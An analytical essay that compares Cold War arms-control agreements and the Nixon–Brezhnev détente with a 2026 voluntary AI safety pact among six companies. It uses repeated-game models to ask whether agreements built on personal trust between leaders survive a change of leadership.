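# Do agreements built on personal relationships survive a change of leaders? Cold War arms control and AI company pacts

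## What makes an agreement depend on its leaders

Rival states and rival companies make agreements as institutions, but particular people negotiate them and eventually leave. In May 1972 the US president Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first formal agreements limiting their countries' nuclear arms. Nixon resigned a little over two years later. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory he had co-founded, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over its daily operations, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Eight weeks later, Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a one-page voluntary safety pact among six US companies. What happens to the commitments in each case?

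The cases differ slightly. Nixon had dealt with Brezhnev himself and then left office. Hassabis had already become DeepMind's chairman, and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, who runs all of Google, represented the company at the White House. A rival who trusted Google mainly because of Hassabis would have had to ask from the start how far that trust extended to Pichai and Kavukcuoglu.

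A *personalised agreement* is one whose making or keeping depends on trust between particular leaders. Such an agreement would never have been made, or would soon lapse, if a leader were replaced by somebody with the same interests and information but no history with the other side. Nobody can test this directly on a real treaty, so the nearest substitute is to look at what the parties did after a leader left. However, a successor may drop an agreement for reasons unrelated to trust. In 2002, for example, nearly 28 years after Nixon's resignation, President George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences because he wanted to deploy them. That change of policy is little evidence of whether the treaty had ever depended on Nixon and Brezhnev's relationship.

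Personal dealings can also help an agreement, because a change of leaders may end a bad relationship as well as a good one. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, model leaders who refuse to cooperate with a counterpart who has cheated them but do not punish that counterpart's country. Cooperation can start again once the cheat leaves office.

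### Reaching, interpreting and keeping a deal

Reaching an agreement, interpreting it, and keeping it can each depend on particular people. Those who call an agreement "personal" are often thinking only of how it was reached.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of US and Soviet missiles, was personal in that first way. Soviet negotiators had walked out in November 1983. According to the Congressional Research Service's catalogue *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), talks resumed in January 1985 and progressed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to count missiles in Asia and accepted an American plan for intrusive inspection. Masters and Baumgartner, in *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, place the turning point at Gorbachev's decision to stop tying the treaty to limits on American missile defence. Once the treaty was in place, inspections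 did not depend on his relationship with Ronald Reagan or on either man staying in power. Inspectors kept visiting missile sites until May 2001, twelve years after Reagan left office and more than nine after Gorbachev did.

Interpretation sits between the two, and it is easy to overlook. Every text leaves questions open, and somebody has to answer them. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty gave that work to a Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent US–Soviet body which, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes it, handled compliance issues and ambiguous situations. The commission could not impose sanctions, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out. On ordinary complaints it seems to have done well all the same: a commentary on the treaty that the Danish site Fredsakademiet carries records that whenever the United States raised a Soviet activity, either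 the activity stopped or further information eased the concern. In 1977, with Nixon three years gone, both governments used the commission to review the treaty and agreed that it had operated effectively. (The commentary gives the official American view, and an early one.)

The commission did not settle the largest question, which concerned space-based defences. By 1986 Moscow held that the treaty confined work on them to the laboratory, while Washington argued for a broad reading that allowed development and testing. Reagan and Gorbachev argued over this in person at Reykjavik, and their disagreement prevented a far bigger deal. Officials can handle routine interpretation, but disagreements about what a treaty is for tend to return to the leaders.

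### What the law adds

States put their agreements into several legal forms, and the form affects how easily a successor can walk away.

A signed treaty does not bind a state until the state formally approves it, a step called *ratification*. In the United States, the president sends the signed treaty to the Senate, two thirds of the senators present must consent, and the president then completes the ratification. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Senate itself does not ratify treaties. The Senate can also stop a treaty without voting it down, because the Foreign Relations Committee can leave it on its calendar indefinitely.

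An *executive agreement* is a US international agreement concluded without that two-thirds vote. Some are legally binding on the president's authority alone, such as the 1973 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to head off situations that might lead to nuclear war. Others go through Congress as ordinary legislation. A 1961 statute, since amended, bars the government from accepting limits on US forces except by treaty or with the approval of Congress, and Congress approved the 1972 Interim Agreement on offensive missiles by joint resolution. Documents that governments describe as "politically binding" rank below both kinds and carry no legal obligation. The Accord ranks lower still, if it can be ranked with these at all. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

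Ratner argues in *The Leftovers* that a treaty has the force of law and in theory binds whoever is president, while less formal agreements are less certain to last. His example is the Iran nuclear deal, which one president concluded and the next abandoned. But American presidents have also left ratified treaties, the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. Ratification seems to make leaving harder, because a president has to withdraw openly and give reasons.

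### Durability means observance

From here on, *durability* means how long the parties keep observing an agreement's terms, whether or not it is legally in force. Counting the years between a treaty's entry into force and its end is easy but often gives the wrong figure.

Counting only the time a treaty was legally in force would give the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) a lifespan of zero. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, and the Senate never voted on it. Yet both governments pledged to keep to its terms, according to the Arms Control Association, and Reagan did not announce until May 1986 that the SALT limits would no longer guide American decisions. The 1972 Interim Agreement was due to run for five years, and when it expired in 1977 the two sides agreed to go on observing it. By contrast, START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range weapons, never took effect,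 even though the US Senate approved it and the Russian parliament did so seven years after it was signed.

A treaty's legal status can also mislead, because a treaty can remain in force while its parties dispute compliance. While the INF Treaty was in force, the United States spent years accusing Russia of testing and deploying a cruise missile that the treaty banned, which Moscow denied. The ABM Treaty was also in force when Washington instructed its delegates to the third five-year review to obtain the dismantling of two Soviet radars, at Krasnoyarsk and Gomel. Those instructions appear in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*.

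To judge whether an agreement depends on its leaders, we should measure how long it is kept after the people who made it leave. But how long an agreement is kept is an imperfect guide to how well it was built. The Congressional Research Service judges that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear forces significantly, and some critics of SALT II complained at the time that its ceilings only matched what both sides already had. Parties may keep an undemanding promise for decades without trust or inspectors. Long observance is therefore better evidence of a well-built agreement when one side had something to gain by cheating.

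### How the parties know

Each side also has to be able to see whether the other is keeping the agreement, or it is back to relying on the other leader's word. Verification is the process by which one country judges whether another is complying. Monitoring is part of that process, and the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* classifies it by where it takes place.

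*National technical means* are satellites and other remote sensors, such as radars and electronic listening posts, that a state uses to check compliance from outside the other's territory. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, treaties deliberately left the term undefined so that the parties could stay flexible about methods. The treaties also protected this monitoring. In the 1972 Interim Agreement (reprinted in Aerospace Corporation, 2021), each side agreed not to interfere with the other's technical means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them.

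*On-site inspection* means sending people into the other party's facilities. It can include permanent observation posts at a factory gate and sensors left at a site. SALT II relied largely on national technical means, and later treaties added inspectors.

Satellite monitoring survives a change of leaders more easily than inspections do. A state would fly its satellites even without a treaty because it wants the intelligence, so a new leader on the other side cannot easily end the monitoring. Inspectors see more, but they have access only while the treaty holds and the host lets them in. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* notes that Russia has suspended its part in New START, the 2010 successor to the earlier strategic arms treaties, and opposes intrusive inspections.

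With either method, sensors and inspectors supply data and analysts interpret them, but leaders still make the political judgement about whether the findings amount to a violation and how to respond. A president who trusts his counterpart may see an ambiguous radar as a technicality, while one who does not may see the same radar as proof of bad faith.

### Three shocks

An agreement can lose its personal support in three ways.

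An agreement can run into trouble when a leader is replaced, even if the new leader doesn't dislike it. The Cold War example is Nixon's resignation in August 1974, and the AI example is Kavukcuoglu's succession to Hassabis. Ratner summarises research by Cathy Xuanxuan Wu, Amanda Licht and Scott Wolford on what they call the turnover trap: a new leader whose intentions are unknown has a reason to act tough to gain a reputation, and foreign rivals have a reason to act tough first. The temptation is stronger if the new leader expects to stay in office for a long time and if outsiders know little about his plans.

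*A relationship sours* when trust breaks down between leaders who both remain in office. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside. Among AI companies, the closest case is Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who founded OpenAI together and later became opponents in court, although Musk had left OpenAI's board well before the lawsuits.

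*A party is absorbed or dissolved.* The Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), and four new states took on the treaty's obligations. DeepMind became part of Google in 2014, and the promises its founders had secured then depended on the new owner. It can even become unclear who the party is. Basu lists Musk's company xAI among the Accord's signatories, while Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists his company SpaceX.

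These shocks can happen together. Gorbachev lost office in the same month that the Soviet Union dissolved, which makes it difficult to say which of the two events an agreement had survived.

### The leaders and what they signed

Five American presidents and four Soviet leaders held office between 1969 and 1991. The pairs of leaders listed below made the main bilateral nuclear agreements of that period. According to the Nuclear Museum, Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the framework of SALT II when they met at Vladivostok in 1974.

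| Leaders | In office together | Agreements signed or settled | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon and Brezhnev | Jan 1969 – Aug 1974 | ABM Treaty (1972) | In force until US withdrawal in 2002 |
| | | SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Approved by joint resolution of Congress |
| | | Prevention of Nuclear War (1973) | Executive agreement |
| | | Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | In force only from 1990 |
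| Ford and Brezhnev | Aug 1974 – Jan 1977 | Vladivostok framework (1974) | Basis for SALT II |
| | | Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (1976) | In force only from 1990 |
| Carter and Brezhnev | Jan 1977 – Jan 1981 | SALT II (1979) | Never ratified |
| Reagan with Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko | Jan 1981 – Mar 1985 | No new nuclear limits | None |
| Reagan and Gorbachev | Mar 1985 – Jan 1989 | INF Treaty (1987) | In force until US withdrawal in 2019 |
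| Bush and Gorbachev | Jan 1989 – Dec 1991 | START (1991) | In force from Dec 1994 |

Brezhnev stayed in power through three full American presidencies and into a fourth, so every change of leader came on the American side until he died in November 1982. Yuri Andropov, Konstantin Chernenko and Gorbachev then each took power within 28 months. The two countries agreed to no new nuclear limits in that period, but the three men inherited the limits Brezhnev had signed, and none of them had negotiated those limits with an American president.

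## Models of cooperation when leaders can be replaced

Andropov, Chernenko and Gorbachev each had to decide whether to keep observing limits that Brezhnev had agreed to. The choice depended partly on what they expected the Americans to do in return. Game theorists study such decisions with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat.

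Suppose two rivals have agreed to limit their missiles. In each period (a year, say), each side either keeps to the limit or cheats by exceeding it. If both comply, each receives a payoff R. If both cheat, each receives a lower payoff, P. If only one cheats, it gets the highest payoff, T, and its rival gets the lowest, S. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, each side does better by cheating, whether its rival complies (5 instead of 3) or cheats (1 instead of 0). Both therefore cheat and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by complying.

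Repeating the game can change this because players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. Under the harshest such rule, the "grim trigger", players cooperate until somebody cheats and then never cooperate again. McGillivray and Smith treat it as the limiting case because if the threat of losing all future cooperation does not deter cheating, no milder threat will.

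The threat only works on players who care about the future. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next period compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today, and a payoff of 1 the year after counts as 0.81. Receiving R for ever is then worth R/(1 − δ), or 30. Cheating brings T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ), or 14. In general, keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating when

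δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

### When cooperation ends with the leader

So far the players have been states that never change. Now suppose that two leaders trust only each other, so that once either leaves, both sides go back to cheating for good. Let p be the chance that both are still in office next period. Since a broken deal pays P in every period, it is simplest to count only what a player gets above P. Cooperation yields R − P now, and again next period if both leaders stay, and so on:

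(R − P)(1 + δp + (δp)² + …) = (R − P)/(1 − δp)

Cheating yields T − P once and nothing extra afterwards. Comparing the two gives the condition for keeping the deal:

δp ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The threshold is still 0.5, but future payoffs now count for less. *Punishing the Prince* (McGillivray and Smith, 2008) discounts a leader's future payoffs in the same way, multiplying δ by the chance that the leader survives in office.

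With δ = 0.9, the deal holds if p = 0.8 (δp = 0.72) but fails if p = 0.5 (δp = 0.45). In the second case, the prospect of a leader's departure ends the deal while both leaders are still in office, because each can work out that the expected future gains no longer justify cooperating now.

Cooperation is harder to sustain with more parties. The Accord has six signatories. Suppose, for illustration, that each company's leader is 90% likely to stay for another period, that departures are independent, and that any one exit ends the pact. The chance that all six stay is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. That makes δp about 0.48, just too low to sustain cooperation. With five signatories and the same odds, δp would be just high enough.

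But the result depends heavily on the harsh assumption that any departure ends the deal. The six-company pact would hold if each departure left at least a 6% chance that cooperation would continue as before. The two-leader deal with p = 0.5 would need a 12% chance. Expected turnover mainly endangers deals that are almost wholly personal or were barely worth keeping anyway.

A deal that binds successors does not depend on p. It needs only δ ≥ 0.5, and 0.9 is well above that. But today's leader has to care what happens to the country after he leaves office. In the model with leader survival in *Punishing the Prince*, leaders receive nothing once they are out. Such a leader, with an even chance of losing his job, would still cheat even if the treaty bound every successor on both sides, because his effective δ is again 0.45. Binding successors therefore protects a deal more reliably from turnover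 on the other side than from the short horizon of one's own leader.

Theorists have also studied games in which players leave at staggered times and newcomers replace them. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2023) credits Kandori (1992) with a "folk theorem" for such games, which shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that benefits them all, even though every player eventually leaves. The newcomers do need some way to learn what happened before they arrived. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) examines how much cooperation is possible among players who live for just two periods and see only a one-bit record of past conduct. Such a record partly substitutes for the acquaintance between two leaders.

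### Punishing the leader and not the country

McGillivray and Smith reach almost the opposite conclusion about turnover. In their model, each country's leader chooses whether to cooperate, and its citizens can replace the leader at a cost K. Leaders get the same payoffs as citizens, plus a value Ψ for each period they hold office. Under *leader-specific punishment*, a leader cooperates unless he or his current counterpart has cheated before, so replacing a leader who has cheated restores cooperation.

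Citizens whose leader has cheated can keep him and receive P, or pay K and go back to receiving R. They should replace him if

K ≤ (R − P)δ/(1 − δ)

With the payoffs used above, that means paying anything up to 18, nine times what a single period of cooperation adds. A leader who expects this knows that cheating will bring him T − R once and cost him Ψ in every later period. He keeps the deal if

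δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + Ψ)

The more a leader values his job, the less patient he needs to be to cooperate. In McGillivray and Smith's example, which has slightly different payoffs, an office worth 10 lowers the patience threshold from one half to one eleventh. The citizens may even want him to cheat, since they could keep the gain and then remove him, but he refuses because he would lose his job.

So in this model the departure of a cheat repairs relations, and the departure of an honest leader does no harm. The authors' example is King Hussein of Jordan. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because he would not enforce sanctions on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. When he died in February 1999 they quickly offered help to his son Abdullah, although there was little sign that Jordan's policy would change. (Jordan's neighbours may also simply have wanted to steady a new king's finances.)

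When a country that has been cheated changes leaders, however, the new leader still remembers the cheating. McGillivray and Smith point out that Fidel Castro nationalised American property in Cuba while Eisenhower was president, and that every later US administration continued to treat Castro as a cheat.

The disagreement with the simple model is about how the other side treats a new leader. If everyone expects the new leader to cheat, the other side cheats first and cooperation ends. If everyone gives the new leader a clean slate, cooperation starts or continues. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling when players are patient enough, so we need data to determine which one applies.

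Leader-specific punishment also works best when leaders are easy to remove. The book's fuller version lets the temptation to cheat vary from one period to the next and gives each leader a 90% chance of surviving each period. The authors then calculate how often cooperation would break down:

| How easily citizens can remove their leaders | Chance of breakdown per period |
|---|---|
| Easily in both countries | Practically zero |
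| Easily in one country only | 1.3% |
| With difficulty in both countries | 52% |
| No separate leaders: each country acts as one player | 48% |

The United States and the Soviet Union were a mixed pair, one with a removable leader and one with an entrenched leader. McGillivray and Smith's 2000 article implied that such a pair gains nothing from leader-specific punishment, because both leaders have to be removable. The book's figures are more favorable to mixed pairs. A reliable partner makes future cooperation worth more, which seems to give even an entrenched leader a reason not to cheat. The article also claimed that targeting leaders never does worse than targeting countries, but in the table it does slightly worse when both leaders are entrenched. Even then, cooperation can restart when a leader who cheated dies.

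These percentages come from invented payoffs, so their order is more informative than their exact values. McGillivray and Smith think the theory applies equally to firms and nations. A board that can easily dismiss its chief executive would be like a democratic electorate, while a founder with voting control would be closer to an autocrat. Economists have a separate theory of informal deals between firms, called relational contract theory.

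### Rivals test a newcomer

A clean slate is less attractive if nobody knows what the new leader is like. *The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) models successive leaders of one state who differ in their resolve, roughly their willingness to fight. Each leader knows his own resolve, but his rivals do not. Both sides therefore posture as tough. A new leader with little resolve bluffs because exposure would invite further demands. Amanda Licht, quoted in Binghamton University's *Turnover test*, calls this a trap because both sides behave in ways that risk a real conflict, even though both would prefer to avoid one.

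Some successions are riskier than others. Wu, Licht and Wolford argue in *Same as the Old Boss* that two kinds of new leader are most likely to be both hard to predict and secure in office: democratic leaders with no ties to their predecessor's supporters, and autocrats who inherit their predecessor's coalition. A democratic leader from the predecessor's party is more predictable. An autocrat who has just overthrown his predecessor is occupied with enemies at home, and rivals may see little point in testing him because he could soon lose power. An autocratic heir is secure enough to turn his attention abroad and, in Licht's account, freer than a democratic heir to do as he pleases.

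Under this scheme, Gerald Ford, Nixon's vice-president, was a fairly safe successor. Carter and Reagan, who each defeated a president of the other party, were riskier, as were the three men who followed Brezhnev.

The theory is about military crises, so applying it to arms control requires assuming that a rival could also test a new leader by building something at the edge of what a treaty allows and waiting to see whether he objects. Cheating would then bring information as well as the payoff T, so the temptation would be strongest just after a succession and should fade as the two sides learn about each other. An agreement that survives a new leader's first years may therefore be past its period of greatest risk.

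Turnover can also encourage patience. Ratner describes research by Schub in which a state whose rival often changes leaders can expect a new counterpart soon, and so has less reason to fight the current one.

### Successors can reopen the deal

Even if everybody knows exactly what the successor wants, the present leader cannot promise on the successor's behalf. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a promise gives little assurance because somebody else will decide whether to keep it.

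Wolford (2012), in *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining*, models how the prospect of a new leader affects bargaining today. A successor may have different preferences about war and can renegotiate inherited agreements, and a leader who makes concessions may lose office. If the likely successor is tougher, the adversary may offer the present leader more than it needs to, to help him stay in power. If the likely successor is softer, the adversary may attack to bring down the present leader and get better terms from the next one. In both cases the adversary responds to a turnover that has not happened yet, as the players do in the repeated game when p is low.

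*Reelection and Renegotiation* (2018) models a milder version, in which a foreign government pays a domestic one to carry out a joint project. The winner of the next election can then try to renegotiate, starting from the terms already agreed. Britain's Labour Party did something like this in 1974, when it took office and reopened the terms on which a Conservative government had joined the European Economic Community.

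If the negotiations have no effect on the election, the two governments in this model sign whenever the project is worth doing now, no matter who is likely to win. In the repeated game, by contrast, a leader's likely departure was enough to prevent a deal. The results differ because here the foreign government pays only if the project goes ahead, so neither side has to make a sacrifice today in the hope of a reward later. A limit on weapons or AI development is harder to arrange this way, because each side gives something up now and relies on the other to keep doing the same. Splitting the limit into small steps would reduce how much each side has at stake.

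Expected turnover matters again when voters respond to the terms of an agreement. A foreign government may offer a friendly incumbent generous terms, partly to help him win and partly because a successor is less likely to abandon a good deal. The opposite holds for a hostile incumbent, who signs only if the election is not too close.

### What inspection and ratification change

The repeated game has assumed that each side always notices cheating. Suppose instead that it notices with probability d in each period. A side that cheats once gains T − R and risks losing all the later gains from cooperation, but only if the other side catches it. The deal holds if

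T − R ≤ d × δp × (R − P)/(1 − δp)

If the deal binds successors, so that p drops out, an 11% chance of detection per period is enough to sustain cooperation. If it depends on two leaders who are 80% likely to stay, the required chance rises to 39%. Inspectors can therefore make up for some uncertainty about who will be in office, but not unlimited uncertainty.

Ratification works partly by reducing T, the payoff from breaking the deal. If it lowers T from 5 to 4, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.33, and every deal in the table below holds.

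| Deal (δ = 0.9) | δp | Holds if cheating is always noticed? | Lowest detection chance that sustains it | Holds if breaking it costs 1 more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds successors | 0.90 | Yes | 11% | Yes |
| Two leaders, p = 0.8 | 0.72 | Yes | 39% | Yes |
| Six leaders, each 90% likely to stay | 0.48 | No | None is enough | Yes |
| Two leaders, p = 0.5 | 0.45 | No | None is enough | Yes |

The last column assumes that anyone who breaks a treaty suffers the extra penalty. Someone who breaks it in secret avoids that penalty until the other side finds out, so ratification is more useful when monitoring is good.

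Faster detection also helps a pact hold, because a "period" in these calculations is the time a cheat can profit before the others respond. Suppose the six companies' figures describe a full year. If the others could detect cheating and respond within six months, δp per period would rise from 0.48 to 0.69, and the pact would hold with the same leaders and the same odds of their leaving.

Monitoring can also produce false alarms, and under a grim trigger a single misread satellite photograph would end cooperation for good. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* combines imperfect observation with leader-specific punishment, in which other countries refuse to deal with a leader they observe cheating but will deal with a successor. Leaders who are easy to replace can then commit to deeper and more reliable cooperation. A false alarm would presumably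 do less lasting damage too, because cooperation could resume under a new leader.

Ratification may also change whom the other side blames. A treaty binds the state, so a successor inherits the obligation and perhaps his predecessor's bad record with it. That helps when a trusted leader leaves, but it weakens the mechanism McGillivray and Smith rely on, in which a country replaces a leader who cheated and starts again with a clean record. It is unclear how far other governments distinguish between the leader and the state. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, note that studies of reputation often don't make clear which of the two it belongs to.

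### Interests, opponents and secrets

Most of these models keep the players' interests fixed or let them vary at random around a fixed level, but McGillivray and Smith also consider a one-off jump in temptation. If T rose from 5 to 10 for a single period, the threshold in that period would be 0.78, so a deal that binds successors (0.9) would survive but one resting on two leaders with p = 0.8 (0.72) would not.

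A lasting change of interests is more serious, because neither patience nor inspections can sustain a deal that one side would rather be without. When George W. Bush decided that he wanted missile defences more than the ABM Treaty, the American payoff from mutual cooperation (R) had, in effect, fallen below the payoff from mutual defection (P).

Domestic opponents also play little part in these models. McGillivray and Smith assume that everyone in a country wants the same thing from abroad and that one person decides, and they leave open whether other states would punish a cabinet, a party or a whole bureaucracy. Such a model cannot include both a president who wants a treaty and a Senate that does not. *Reelection and Renegotiation* does include rival parties, and finds that a hostile opposition party can hurt a friendly negotiator. If the party becomes too extreme to win the election, the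 foreign side has less need to make concessions as insurance against it. Earlier theory held that a hostile legislature helps a friendly negotiator, because the foreign side has to offer more to get the deal approved. *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026) draws on ancient China for a theory centred on the constraints that new leaders face at home.

Unlike the turnover trap, the simple repeated game has no private information, so both players know p and each other's payoffs. In practice, p may be the hardest number to find out, because governments conceal leaders' illnesses and boards do not announce a chief executive's dismissal in advance. A rival who overestimates the chance of a departure may cheat on a leader who was going to stay.

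## How the Nixon–Brezhnev détente eroded, 1972–1976

Leonid Brezhnev had to judge how long Richard Nixon would last in office, but he would not do so publicly. In June 1973 reporters asked him about Watergate, the scandal over a break-in at Democratic Party offices and the White House's efforts to hide its involvement. He said it did not enter his mind to wonder whether Nixon had lost influence, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Nixon merits my profound respect*. Nixon resigned fourteen months later. By the spring of 1976 his successor, Gerald Ford, had stopped using the word *détente*, the usual name for the easing of tension that Nixon and Brezhnev had begun.

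Détente did not depend entirely on Nixon. He and Brezhnev presided over six very different agreements within thirteen months, and some of them outlasted both men by decades. Since the same two leaders were behind all six, their relationship cannot explain why some lasted and others did not.

### What the two sides agreed

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The US Senate approved the ABM Treaty, which had no end date. It limited each country to two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles, so that neither could hope to attack first and then block the retaliation.

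Under the five-year Interim Agreement, neither side could start building new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, the ceilings for submarine missiles were 710 launchers for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, and a country had to retire older launchers to reach them. Both could keep modernising what they had. The Aerospace Corporation describes the agreement as a "holding action" while the two sides negotiated a fuller one.

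Three days later Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles, a twelve-point declaration. They promised restraint and non-interference in each other's internal affairs, and said they would do their utmost to avoid military confrontations. They also agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with these aims. The full text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Basic Principles of Relations* (1972), contains no end date, no means of verification and no definition of such an advantage. In June 1973 they signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which was legally binding but similar in content. It added a promise to consult urgently if a dangerous situation arose.

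The Incidents at Sea Agreement set working rules for the US and Soviet navies, whose ships had been colliding. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it during the 1972 summit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it forbids simulated attacks, requires surveillance ships to keep a safe distance and requires warnings when submarines are exercising nearby. Complaints go through the naval attachés in each capital, and delegations meet every year to review them. The first meeting led to a 1973 protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships.

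The trade package was the most complicated. The Senate Finance Committee's *Background Materials Relating to the United States-Soviet Union Commercial Agreements* (1974) describes a series of interrelated agreements covering trade, transport, taxation and lending by the US Export-Import Bank. Moscow wanted American credit and "most favoured nation" status, which would subject Soviet goods to the same ordinary tariffs that the US charged most of its trading partners. Only Congress could grant that status. The main trade agreement would take effect when the two governments exchanged written notices of acceptance, according to a US statement in the files of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1975).

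### From the October war to Angola

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The agreement on preventing nuclear war was less than four months old. When the ceasefire faltered, Brezhnev threatened to send in Soviet forces on his own, and Washington put American forces around the world on higher alert. Brezhnev later told Ford that he had spent a night that summer at Nixon's house in California arguing that they had to prevent another war in the region. He and Nixon were on good terms and both still in office, so no change of leader explains why their promises achieved so little. (A defender of the promises could reply that the two governments did end the crisis by talking.)

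Watergate weakened Nixon slowly, which gave Moscow time to adjust. Time's *Kremlin Cover-Up on Watergate* reports that the Soviet press ignored the scandal for months, presumably to spare Brezhnev embarrassment. History News Network's *Brezhnev Tried to Lift Nixon's Spirits* recounts that in the summer of 1974 Brezhnev sent Nixon a secret message of support, saying he knew Nixon would not "crack under the pressure". Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recorded that Nixon told him he hoped Brezhnev did not believe the rumours of Nixon's resignation.

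Within days of Nixon's resignation, Walter Stoessel, the US ambassador in Moscow, wrote in a cable that Brezhnev felt most comfortable with Western leaders he knew personally and had just lost the three he was closest to (State Department, *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*). Georges Pompidou of France had died in April, Willy Brandt had resigned as West German chancellor in May, and now Nixon had gone. Stoessel thought that Brezhnev, "thrice bitten", might want a more formal relationship with Ford, although that was not his natural inclination.

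Even so, Stoessel expected no major change in Soviet policy. By the last summit the Soviets had probably begun to see Nixon as a "wasting asset", and they had avoided identifying too closely with him. They had also sounded out visiting Democrats and Republicans about whether the policy would survive him. Henry Kissinger, whom they knew and respected, was staying on as secretary of state. Brezhnev based his approach to the West on his view of the Soviet national interest, which Nixon's fall did not change.

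Stoessel also considered whether Moscow would test the new president, as the turnover trap predicts. He expected that it would not, partly because pressure might make Ford more hawkish, but he did not expect any favours either. Kissinger was more cautious and advised Ford to tell Dobrynin that many Americans would be watching for any attempt to exploit the transition.

Brezhnev's first letter to Ford fits Stoessel's reading. In the letter, dated 11 August and included in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *U.S.-U.S.S.R. Presidential Exchanges* (1974), he welcomed Ford's promise of continuity, called the Soviet line "invariable" and accepted a renewed invitation to visit the United States in 1975. Such letters are polite by design, and Brezhnev never made the visit. American intelligence officials were gloomier than Stoessel. According to The Durango Herald's *Nixon resignation worried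 Soviet leaders*, they thought Brezhnev could lose standing in the Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, but he kept his post for another eight years.

#### The trade agreement collapses

The trade package broke down in January 1975, but its troubles began in 1972, when the Soviet government imposed a prohibitive exit tax on educated Jews who wanted to emigrate. Senator Henry Jackson responded with an amendment that tied trade benefits to freer emigration, according to the encyclopedia article *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. JTA's *U.S.-Soviet Loans Signed* reports that the amendment had 76 backers in the Senate by early 1973. After the October war, Senator Adlai Stevenson added a limit of $300 million over four years on Export-Import Bank loans to the Soviet Union.

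Kissinger tried to broker a compromise on emigration. On 18 December 1974, while meeting Dobrynin, he learned from a Soviet news agency report that Moscow had published a letter about the supposed compromise, which Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko had handed him in October. Kissinger was furious and said that publication could cause the trade bill to fail. Dobrynin replied that the bill was worse than the 1972 terms anyway, according to his own record, released by the History and Public Policy Program. Ford signed the Trade Act on 3 January 1975, and on 14 January Kissinger announced that the Soviet Union would not bring the trade agreement into force.

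The Americans disagreed about the reason. Kissinger accused Congress of linking trade to emigration "without subtlety or understanding of Soviet politics", according to JTA's *Kissinger*. Jackson and Charles Vanik, who had led the campaign in the House, argued that the Soviets had wanted billions in credit and lost interest when they saw the limit on it, according to JTA's *Jackson*. Both obstacles, the emigration condition and the credit limit, came from Congress.

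#### Vladivostok and a failing Brezhnev

Arms control talks continued in the meantime. In November 1974, fifteen weeks after taking office, Ford met Brezhnev near Vladivostok. They settled on equal ceilings of 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. According to the Gerald R. Ford Foundation's *Salt II Discussions with USSR*, Ford believed they would sign a treaty once technicians had "ironed out the few remaining problems". But the ceilings were not a formal agreement, and *SALT Treaties* describes nearly five more years of stalemate before the two sides turned them into one.

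On the train from the airport, Brezhnev told Ford that he did not want to hide the "personal affinity" between himself and Nixon, but that the two men had also acted from the standpoint of world interests. He said that his government tried to abide scrupulously by the 1972 agreements. He also complained, asking that it be kept off the record, that the arms talks had taken a wrong course and had achieved no real limitation. The American minutes are in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vladivostok Summit* (1974).

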